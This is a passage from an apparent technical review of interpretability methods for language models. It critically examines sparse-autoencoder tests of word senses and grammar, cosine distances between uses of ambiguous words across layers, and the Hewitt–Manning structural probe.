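The template matters because GPT-2 is a decoder, so its representation of "space" can't include information from "between his teeth", which comes later. The test therefore has to use a copy of the word placed after the sentence.

To see what the top features stand for, Minegishi and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix and listed the tokens it makes more likely. For the astronauts, the list begins with "flight", "plane", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the teeth, it begins with "Layout", "occupied", "spaces" and "vacated", although "shuttle" appears there too. The lists for "ball" are less convincing. For the dance, four of the first five tokens are fragments such as "oons" and "oon", which continue the spelling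 of "balloons". For the sporting sense, the list includes "handler" and "player". PS-Eval would count this pair as a success because the features differ, even though one seems to concern spelling. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature can reflect something other than the word's meaning.

Accuracy rises with the size of the dictionary and then levels off. Guessing would give 50 percent:

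| Expansion ratio | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at layer 4 (%) | 60.1 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Accuracy at layer 6 (%) | 49.8 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.9 |

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the benefit ends near a ratio of 64, but at layer 6 accuracy was still rising at 128. They also tested SAEs released by other researchers. One for GPT-2 small reached 66 percent, but one for Gemma-2-2B reached only 52 percent. Gemma is the more capable model, so its low score is more likely due to the dictionary, the choice of layer or the top-feature rule than to Gemma's inability to distinguish senses.

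ReLU had a higher F1 than JumpReLU and TopK. F1 combines precision (how often pairs with the same top feature have the same meaning) with recall (how often pairs with the same meaning have the same top feature). An SAE with the same top feature for every sentence would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. At layer 4, ReLU scored 0.762. The best JumpReLU version scored 0.667, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so its top feature was almost always the same whatever the word meant. TopK with $k = 384$ had a lower F1, 0.655, but the highest precision of all, 0.694, and its precision and recall together imply an accuracy of about 67 percent. F1 therefore supports ReLU's lead but does not reliably rank the others.

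These SAEs are also barely sparse. The ReLU version had 531 active features, and the JumpReLU versions had between 729 and 831, to represent a vector of 768 numbers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a few dozen active features as typical. A rule based on the most strongly active feature therefore ignores hundreds of others, and the results may not hold for the sparser SAEs in common use.

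### Why specificity misleads

Minegishi and colleagues use specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features, to judge where in the model senses become distinct. Specificity rises from about layer 6 onwards, which they read as a sign that GPT-2 interprets ambiguous words gradually. They also trained separate SAEs on the outputs of attention, the feed-forward step and the residual stream at layer 4. The attention SAE had the highest specificity and the lowest F1.

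But an SAE that chose its top feature at random would get almost perfect specificity. With 24,576 features, two random choices would match once in 24,576 cases, so specificity would be 99.996 percent. Recall would be close to zero for the same reason, and accuracy would be 50 percent. Minegishi and colleagues calculate an even smaller chance of a match and also conclude that specificity is unreliable on its own. Anything that makes top features vary more from sentence to sentence will raise specificity, whether or not the variation reflects differences in meaning.

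Reconstruction error and the number of active features rise with depth along with specificity, so the top feature in later layers may be more specific because it depends more on incidental details of the sentence. Accuracy is lower at layer 6 than at layer 4 at every expansion ratio except 128, although it should improve if the senses were becoming easier to separate. These two layers cover only the beginning of the rise in specificity, so the comparison doesn't show what happens in later layers.

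The attention result has a similar weakness, because the words that attention draws on differ in every pair, even when the meaning is the same. Attention's low F1 is consistent with this. The architecture already implies that attention contributes to disambiguation, and the specificity score adds little further evidence.

### The labels behind the test

PS-Eval also depends on WiC's "same" or "different" labels, which assume a particular choice about how finely to divide a word's meanings. For example, WiC gives the label "same" to "space" in a pair where one use refers to an open space in the jungle and the other to a gap between teeth. An SAE with one feature for clearings and another for gaps would fail this pair, although the distinction is sensible.

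Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, compared such judgements with word sense disambiguation (WSD), in which a system chooses a word's sense from a list. They tested six open chat models on both tasks, using 20 words with clearly separate senses and letting the models reason before they answered. Average accuracy on same-or-different questions was 78.5 percent, rising to 84.9 percent when the question included a list of senses. When the models chose the sense in a single sentence from the same list, accuracy was 92.7 percent. So the models could often identify both senses but still gave the wrong answer about the pair.

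In most of their errors, the models judged a word to have two different meanings where the label gave one. Without the list, they recognised 93.5 percent of the pairs with different meanings but only 66.4 percent of those with the same meaning. One model, for example, separated a sports or social club from a club that makes administrative decisions, although both were labelled as organised groups. Zhou and colleagues had people re-examine a sample of errors. For the 20 words, the annotators agreed with the model in 39 of 120 cases. On a second set, built like the original WiC from the fine distinctions in the WordNet dictionary, they agreed with it in 76 of 140. These are shares of the models' errors, not of all the labels, but they mean that a model would have to match some labels the annotators rejected to get a perfect score on WiC-style pairs.

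Zhou and colleagues tested answers to prompts, so their percentages don't directly measure SAE features. In one experiment that resembles PS-Eval, they had each model choose a sense for each sentence separately, then compared the choices. For the smaller Mistral model, accuracy rose from 61.5 to 82.3 percent. PS-Eval also compares two separate choices, but those choices are among thousands of features that nobody has matched to dictionary senses. A low PS-Eval score may therefore mean that the features divide up meaning differently from the dictionary.

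### How many concepts share a feature

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) also tested whether features are specific, using categories that are easier to label: parts of speech, types of named entity, emotions and topics. For each category they took the 80 neurons, or SAE features, with the highest average activation, and counted how many appeared in every category's list. In Gemma-2-2B, about 38 percent of the top neurons were common to all four parts of speech. The share fell to about 18 percent in an SAE with 16,000 features, and further in one with 65,000.

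A shared feature might still distinguish the categories by how strongly it activates, so Fereidouni and colleagues compared the whole distribution of activations in each category. Their score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For parts of speech, the average score was 0.343 for the model's own neurons, 0.539 for the smaller SAE and 0.600 for the larger one. Some of the gain may come from sparsity itself, because the score is 1 by definition when all of a feature's activations belong to one category. For example, a rare feature that activates on only two nouns in the test data scores 1.

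Their interventions provide stronger evidence. Their new method weakens an activation in proportion to the probability that its value came from the target category. They measured how much this reduced the model's accuracy on the target category compared with the other categories. The method was more precise on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant features to zero was more precise in only 19 of 40, which is expected if many features still carry information about several categories. Together, the results support the view that SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do, but that few features represent only one concept.

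### A catalogue of grammatical features

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest SAE catalogue of grammar so far. They chose 145 properties from linguistics textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, ranging from plural nouns and the past tense to the passive, metaphor and politeness. For each property, they wrote 50 sentences that have it and 50 close counterparts that lack it, for example replacing the passive "is eaten" with "eats". They ran all the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE on each of its 32 layers.

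Jing and colleagues call a feature "on" if its activation is at or above its median. They rank features by two probabilities:

$$PS = \Pr[\text{on with the property} \mid \text{off without it}]$$
$$PN = \Pr[\text{off without the property} \mid \text{on with it}]$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, because a feature needs both to be high. GPT-4o then checks the ten best features for each property. The selected English features score an average of 0.82 in syntax, 0.79 in pragmatics, 0.78 in semantics and 0.75 in morphology.

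The scores are probably too high, because the same 50 pairs serve both to choose the best features from a very large dictionary and to score them, so some features will do well by luck. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), which tests SAE features on 13 grammatical phenomena, guards against this by keeping a fifth of the sentence pairs for testing. A feature could also pass by detecting a single word. One pair for politeness contrasts "Would you please sit down" with "Please sit down", so a feature for the word "would" could pass. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses stricter targets that pair a word with its grammatical role, such as "actor" as the subject.

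Interventions could show whether Llama uses the features when it writes. Jing and colleagues set a feature to 10 to strengthen it or to 0 to remove it, and did the same with random features from the same layer. The effects were too small for people to see, so GPT-4o judged whether the property had become more or less prominent in the output. The figures are percentages of runs in which it did:

| Property | Layer | Strengthened | Random control | Removed | Random control |
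|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 26 | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Jing and colleagues report clear causal effects for all the features they tested. Their table supports this for the politeness feature, and for the linking-verb feature when it was strengthened. Removing the past-tense feature had hardly more effect than removing a random one, and removing the simile feature had less. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features make up for the missing one. Strengthening features worked better, but it used an activation of 10, which is extreme. At layer 8, the selected English morphology features have an average maximum activation of only 0.35, so the past-tense experiment pushed the model far outside its normal range.

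### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can fit a feature well even if the model never learned anything corresponding to that feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one random version, the token embeddings were also random, although each token still had its own vector. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then tried to identify which tokens activated each feature, using only its explanation.

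In the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. In a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance. This suggests that the easy features come from the starting vector that all occurrences of a token normally share. Even a random network gives every "left" the same starting vector, and some of it survives in the residual stream. An SAE can find a feature for "left" there, and "activates on the word *left*" is an accurate explanation of it.

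Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random ones. They stress that their claim is only that average explanation scores can't show that SAEs find more than a random network contains, not that SAEs find nothing more. Other results also limit the finding. Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones, and the gap in Heap and colleagues' own data was wider for the smallest Pythia model. Karvonen and colleagues had found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

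PS-Eval has an advantage here because both sentences in a pair contain the same word. A feature that activates on every "space" would label every pair "same" and score no better than chance. However, Minegishi and colleagues' baseline randomises the choice of feature, not the language model, and they don't report how an SAE on an untrained GPT-2 would score.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the control by keeping the language model trained and making parts of the SAE random. In one version, the dictionary directions were fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting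 known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits.

An SAE under the looser restriction can still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any other direction. Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data avoids this ambiguity, because they made the vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four types of SAE reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. If language models behave similarly, an SAE is more likely to have a feature for the usual sense of a word than for a rare one.

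### Massive activations

If a feature belongs to the model, a second SAE trained on the same data should find it too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, and matched features across runs if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the model predicts text when that feature is set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

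They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These values make a single direction account for 97 percent of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. An SAE can rebuild a large value along that direction in many ways. Suppose the value is $(10, 0)$. One feature $(1, 0)$ with an activation of 10 reproduces it, and so do two features, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, with activations of 6.25 each, because their second components cancel. TopK does not favor either solution, so different runs find different ones. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves $(5, 3.75)$ or $(5, -3.75)$, which disrupts the model badly even though the feature has no meaning of its own.

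A penalty on total activation favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added one to TopK in GPT-2, agreement among the top 50 features rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The standard types of SAE show the same difference:

| Model | Variance along one direction (%) | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 6.0 | 32.0 | 97.0 |
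| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 95.0 |

The last three columns give the percentage of the top 50 features that recur in another run. Minegishi and colleagues also used GPT-2, and their ReLU variant with a penalty had the best F1. Unstable features might explain part of its lead, but Delisle and Tan did not run PS-Eval. Massive activations also occur at only a few positions, which may not include the target words.

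The dominant direction also makes reconstruction scores misleading. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and information about senses and grammar could easily be in that part. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 features then recurred. This matters for sparse feature circuits because researchers choose the features in them by a similar measure of importance. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses such circuits to study how models process sentences.

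Removing the dominant direction helps less across the whole dictionary, where only 44 to 68 percent of features recur from one run to the next. The past-tense feature in *LinguaLens*, for example, is number 4016 at layer 8 of one particular SAE. Another run might split the past tense among several features or have no close match for it.

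## Distances between occurrences of an ambiguous word

Researchers can measure the distance between a word's hidden states in two sentences. This needs no dictionary, so it avoids the instability of SAE features. If a layer represents the senses of "left", two uses that mean "departed" should be closer to each other than to a use that means the opposite of "right".

### Cosine distance and the direction that all vectors share

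Most studies compare the directions of the two vectors and ignore their lengths. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, and cosine distance is one minus the similarity:

$$d(h_A, h_B) = 1 - \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A \rVert \, \lVert h_B \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Suppose that hidden states had two numbers and a model produced these for "left":

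| Text up to "left" | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| "She had left" | (4, 3) |
| "The guests left" | (3, 4) |
| "Turn left" | (4, −3) |

The two verbs are 0.04 apart, while "turn left" is 0.72 from the first verb and 1.00 from the second, so the senses separate well. This conclusion depends on the 0.04 because different neighbours alone will move a word's vector. A distance of 0.72 means little until the researcher knows how far apart two uses with the same sense usually are.

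In real models, the hidden states of all words tend to point in roughly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. We can imitate this by adding a third number, 15, to each of the three states. The differences between the states stay the same, but every distance shrinks to a tenth of its previous value, leaving "She had left" and "Turn left" only 0.072 apart. Someone who saw only this figure might think the model hardly distinguished the two.

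A large number can also change which vectors look similar. If the third number is 5 instead of 15 for "The guests left", the two verbs are 0.11 apart, which is more than the 0.072 between "She had left" and "Turn left". Scott and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who found that a few such "rogue dimensions" can dominate cosine similarity in transformers.

### Varied contexts and separate senses

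Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average similarity of about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8. It then climbed steeply, to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted this baseline from the self-similarity of a word, which is the average cosine similarity between its occurrences:

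$$\text{SelfSim}^*(w) = \text{average}\,\cos(\text{two uses of } w) - \text{average}\,\cos(\text{two random words})$$

If a word has a self-similarity of 0.95 and random words have an average similarity of 0.99, the word's occurrences differ more from each other than unrelated words do. Without the subtraction, a reader could take the 0.95 to mean that context hardly affects the word.

The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, so the vectors became more specific to their contexts. But the words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation comes more from the variety of a word's contexts than from its number of meanings. The distance between two uses of "bank" may therefore come largely from the sentences around the word.

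In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) plotted BERT's hidden states for the word "die" in sentences from Wikipedia. The hidden states formed separate clusters for three meanings, and within one cluster, a sentence's position was related to the number of deaths it described.

For a quantitative test, they used a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They averaged BERT's states for each sense, then gave every new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. This simple method had an F1 of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing a word's most frequent sense. Its score rose with each layer. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) reviews a 2019 study by Wiedemann and colleagues, who also got good results by letting the nearest individual occurrences vote. Because the labels come from many different sentences,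 these classifiers are better evidence for word senses than a plain distance, although the first one gained only 6.3 points over choosing the most frequent sense.

Coenen and colleagues also joined pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses. One pair contained "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach." When BERT processed the sentences separately, 2.43 percent of the words were nearer to the average for the wrong sense in the final layer. When "and" joined the sentences, this rose to 8.23 percent. Adding a random sentence did not have this effect. A word's position therefore depends partly on other uses of the same word nearby, even when a reader could easily tell the senses apart.

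### Closer states, different predictions

Scott and colleagues measured distances in three decoders and compared them with the models' predictions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, Llama-3.2-3B has 28 and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Each model processed 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms and 86 to 94 pairs with polysemes.

Scott and colleagues read the predictions with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. The lens applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works because all layers add to the same residual stream. The result is a provisional probability for every possible next token, but the lens can miss information that an early layer holds in a form the output matrix can't use. They acknowledge that the lens is unreliable for some models.

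To compare the predictions in two contexts, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is 0 when the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it is large when tokens that are likely in one context are very unlikely in the other. Some values for Llama became infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked the divergences in the two larger models on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for homonyms are as follows, with means for GPT-2 and medians for the others:

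| Measure | Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | GPT-2 | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | Llama | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Qwen | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| KL divergence | GPT-2 | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| KL rank | Llama | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the distance rises and then falls while the predictions keep diverging. The figures only partly support Scott and colleagues' claim that the predictions differ most where the distance is smallest. GPT-2's distance in the late layers is still more than twice its distance in the early layers, and Qwen's rises again in the last layer, to 0.50. The researchers also set the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at their first results, which makes the differences between the groups look somewhat more certain than they are.

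States can move closer together while their predictions diverge, because cosine distance weights all directions equally, while the output matrix weights some more than others. Suppose the two states for "bank" are (4, 2, 0) and (4, −2, 0) in a middle layer, and (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1) in a late layer. Their cosine distance falls from 0.40 to 0.12. Suppose also that only two next tokens are possible, and that the output matrix makes the difference between their scores five times the third number. Both middle states then give each token a probability of 50 percent. The late states give the first token a probability of 99 percent in one context and 1 percent in the other.

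Scott and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the late states still affect the predictions. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 polyseme pairs per model. In one usable pair from the published list, the clue comes before the word "bank": "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". After each patch, they counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the inserted state came from. For homonyms, the matching share was 23 to 34 percent in early layers, 66 to 79 percent in middle layers and 95 to 97 percent in late layers. For polysemes, it reached 93 to 97 percent in late layers.

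In their last experiment, they ablated one layer at a time and measured how much the distance between the contexts shrank in later layers. In GPT-2, ablating a layer in the first half of the model removed nearly all of the distance, but ablating one near the end removed only about a tenth. Qwen showed a similar pattern, with a turning point near layer 30. In Llama, the distance shrank by only 4 to 14 percent on average, yet the KL divergence fell by 95 to 100 percent at every depth.

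Scott and colleagues found no explanation for this difference, since Llama and Qwen share much of their architecture. Setting a whole layer to zero is a drastic change, so the damage may be a poor measure of what the layer normally contributes. A percentage reduction in KL divergence is also hard to interpret for Llama because some of the original values were infinite.

### Were the distances about meaning?

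None of Scott and colleagues' pairs uses a word in the same sense in two unrelated sentences. Their closest control is a word in two sentences with a different order, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They ran it only on Llama:

| Median distance | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same word, different order | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

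At every layer, homonyms were further apart than the same word in reordered sentences, so a change of word order can't account for their distance. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences share few. A stricter control would compare two sentences about money that both use "bank" but otherwise differ, as the same-meaning pairs in PS-Eval do. The distances for the reordered sentences also rise and then fall, although "cat" has the same meaning throughout, so the shape of the curve is not specific to ambiguity. From early to middle layers, these distances rise by more than the homonym distances do.

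Some pairs could not have tested word senses. Scott and colleagues list "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" among the pairs they used in all three models. A decoder's state at "pen" must be identical in these two sentences because the words up to that point are the same. They also pair "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The states at "bank" can differ here, but nothing up to that point in the first sentence indicates a riverbank.

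Part of speech is another confound, as it was for "left" in the 2021 BERT study. This set also includes "left", as a direction and as a verb. Other pairs contrast a noun with a verb, such as "beautiful red rose" with "morning sun rose", and reading a "book" with "book a flight". Different kinds of words follow nouns and verbs, so the predictions would diverge even if the model encoded nothing about a word's meaning beyond its part of speech.

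The 95 percent result for the late-layer patches is weaker evidence than it appears. After the last layer, only the output matrix remains, so exchanging the states at a word necessarily exchanges the predictions. A patch a few layers earlier leaves little computation that could change the result. Exchanging the states of two completely different words would probably work about as well. The vector also contains grammar, topic and the preceding words, so the effect may not come from the word's sense. The middle-layer result is more informative, because most of the predictions carried over even though the model could still draw on the original context in the many remaining layers.

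The way pairs were selected also contributes to the divergence in predictions. Scott and colleagues kept a pair for the distance measurements only if its KL divergence was above 0.5, and at least 156 of 190 candidate homonym pairs remained. Selection matters more for patching, which required a KL divergence above 1 and two contexts that shared less than 40 percent of their top predictions.

Because homonyms and polysemes gave similar results, Scott and colleagues conclude that both depend on the same general mechanism. The results could also be similar because the measurements mostly reflect differences in context, which both groups have. In addition, the meanings of some polysemes were not closely related. One pair was green "tea" and "tea" as slang for gossip, and another was a cargo "ship" and the verb "ship", which means wanting two characters to become a couple.

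### Where the separation peaks

The study with the best controls gives a less uniform result. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 21 encoders and decoders on ten sentences for each of a homonym's two senses. They measured angles in degrees because cosine changes very little between small angles. Their D-score is the average similarity between uses with the same sense minus the average between uses with different senses. They correct both averages with a baseline from random words before subtracting. A D-score of 15 means roughly that, after this correction, uses with the same sense are 15 degrees closer together than uses with different senses.

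| Model | Type | Layer with the highest D-score (English) | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 large | encoder | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| BERT base | encoder | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 small | decoder | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | decoder | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | decoder | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | decoder | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

For the Llama and Qwen models, the rise and fall still appears with these controls, but in earlier layers. Llama-3.2-3B separates senses best at layer 6, and its D-score is already falling in the middle layers, where Scott and colleagues measured their largest raw distances. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) also found that Llama 2 encodes word meaning in its lower layers and more weakly in its higher layers.

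The two largest versions of GPT-2, by contrast, separate senses best in their last layer, so they show no late fall in separation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a cosine-based score that is lower when senses are better separated. For the standard 12-layer GPT-2, the score falls from 0.418 at layer 7 to its minimum of 0.290 at layer 11. For the encoder ELECTRA, the score is lowest at layer 6 and more than doubles by layer 11.

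Anisotropy may explain part of the late fall in distance between homonyms that Scott and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. According to Ethayarajh, random words in this model become much more similar after layer 8, where the fall occurs, and if all words move closer together, the senses of one word will too. Scott and colleagues did not subtract a baseline, but they argue that this would make raw distances too small in the middle layers instead, because Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) found that anisotropy in decoders peaks there. The two accounts differ on where the vectors are most alike, and measuring the baseline on the same sentences would show which is correct.

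The encoders scored high partly because they have access to clues that come after the ambiguous word. This could help explain how DeBERTa, with 434 million parameters, scored higher than a Llama model with 8 billion. Larger models did not always score higher within a family either. D-scores were much lower in Chinese, perhaps because many of the models learned mainly from English text.

Ma and colleagues also confirmed that part of speech matters by comparing homonyms whose two senses share a part of speech with an equal number whose senses do not. The models almost always separated the senses better when the part of speech differed, although the paper's conclusion states the reverse, apparently by mistake. In English, this advantage usually peaked in an earlier layer than the overall D-score did, so the later layers probably add information about meaning that part of speech alone does not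 provide.

### Agreement with human judgements

Labelling two uses of a word as the same or different senses doesn't show how closely their meanings are related. To measure this, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, wrote 812 pairs of short Spanish sentences that usually differ in a single modifier. "Aceite" (oil), for example, is olive oil in one sentence and motor oil in another. They asked 131 native speakers to rate how closely related the word's meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.35 when the sense was the same and 2.11 when it was different.

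Because so little else changes, these pairs largely avoid the problem of unrelated contexts. Spanish modifiers follow the noun, though, so Rivière and colleagues could only test encoders. English pairs such as "olive oil" and "motor oil" would work for decoders as well, since the modifier comes first.

In BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 12 layers, the distance at layer 6 best distinguished same-sense from different-sense pairs. Agreement with the human ratings improved up to layer 7 and then hardly changed. The highest correlation was 0.61, whereas one person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with those of the others. Whether the sense was the same explained 61 percent of the variance in the average ratings, while BETO's distances explained 36 percent.

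Compared with people, all the models Rivière and colleagues tested placed uses of a word with the same sense too far apart and uses with different senses too close together. The researchers suggest that the starting vector, which mixes all of a word's meanings, still influences the later layers.

Other encoders had different curves. Agreement with the ratings rose and then fell across the layers of ALBERT models, but rose and stayed level in BERT and RoBERTa models. This difference was much smaller in English models. The curves show how well distance predicts human ratings at each layer, so a falling curve doesn't mean that the two senses have moved closer together.

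A model's answers can match human judgements better than its hidden states do. Scott and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Capone and colleagues, who asked chat models to rate the similarity of word uses. The ratings agreed moderately with human judgements but only weakly with the distances between the models' vectors. Scott and colleagues propose that the late fall in distance explains this. This may be right, but they measured base models without chat training and collected no ratings. Xie, Ma and colleagues (*Context and POS in Action*, 2025) compared 55 people with language models on Chinese homonyms, but they also obtained the models' ratings through prompts, which do not measure distances between hidden states.

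The choice of layer matters for search systems, which often rank texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Scott and colleagues suggest taking these vectors from middle layers, though they did not test a search system. The peaks in Ma and colleagues' results differ so much that a fixed rule would suit only some models. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites the fall in late layers as a reason to report results for every layer.

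Another method may still identify the sense at a layer where the distance is small. In the earlier example with three numbers, the late states (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1) are only 0.12 apart, but the sign of the last number separates them. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear transformation to bring uses with the same sense closer together. It raised BERT's score only from 71.1 to 71.5 in the final layer but helped considerably more in earlier layers, so those layers contained information about senses that the original distances only partly reflected. Scott and colleagues did not train a classifier on their decoders' late layers, so their results don't show whether the senses become harder to identify there or only closer together.

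## Probes that read sentence structure from hidden states

Coenen and colleagues improved their test of word senses by training a linear transformation of BERT's hidden states before they measured distances. A similar transformation can reveal grammatical structure, and the best-known probe for sentence structure consists only of such a transformation.

An ordinary probe reads one property from one hidden state. For example, it can compute $w \cdot h + b$ from a noun's hidden state $h$ and classify the noun as plural when the result is positive. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled nouns and leaves the language model unchanged. A dependency tree does not fit this format because it describes the whole sentence rather than a single word.

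### A tree as a table of distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, solved this by converting the tree into distances. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the words "The" and "cabinet" attach to "keys", "keys" attaches to "are", and "to", "the" and "old" attach to "cabinet". These six links give the following distances:

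| | The | keys | to | the | old | cabinet | are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| keys | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| to | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| old | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cabinet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| are | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The structural probe learns a matrix $B$ that reproduces this table from the hidden states. Its estimate of the distance between words $i$ and $j$ is a squared length:

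$$\hat{d}_{ij} = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and the model produces (0, 0, 5) for "are", (1, 0, −2) for "keys" and (1, 1, 5) for "cabinet". The squared distance from "are" is 50 for "keys" and only 2 for "cabinet", so choosing the nearer noun would give the wrong subject. If $B$ drops the third number, the squared distance becomes 1 for "keys" and 2 for "cabinet", as in the table. The third number might encode topic or something else unrelated to the tree.

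Training looks for the $B$ that minimises the average error over all sentences $S$:

$$\min_B \sum_S \frac{1}{|S|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big| d_{ij} - \hat{d}_{ij} \big|$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the true distance and $|S|$ is the number of words. Dividing by $|S|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the result.

To recover a tree from the estimates, the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree. The algorithm goes through the pairs of words from the smallest distance to the largest, links each pair unless the link would close a loop, and stops when all the words are connected. With perfect estimates, the six pairs at distance 1 form the correct tree. Suppose instead that the probe estimates 1.1 for "keys" and "cabinet", 1.3 for "cabinet" and "are", and 1.6 for "keys" and "are", with everything else correct. The algorithm then links "cabinet" to "are" and skips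 the pair "keys" and "are", because they are already connected through "cabinet".

Five of the six links are still correct, which gives an undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) of 83 percent. The score weights every link equally, which is a weakness here because the only wrong link is the one that determines whether the verb should be "is" or "are".

Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with annotated grammar:

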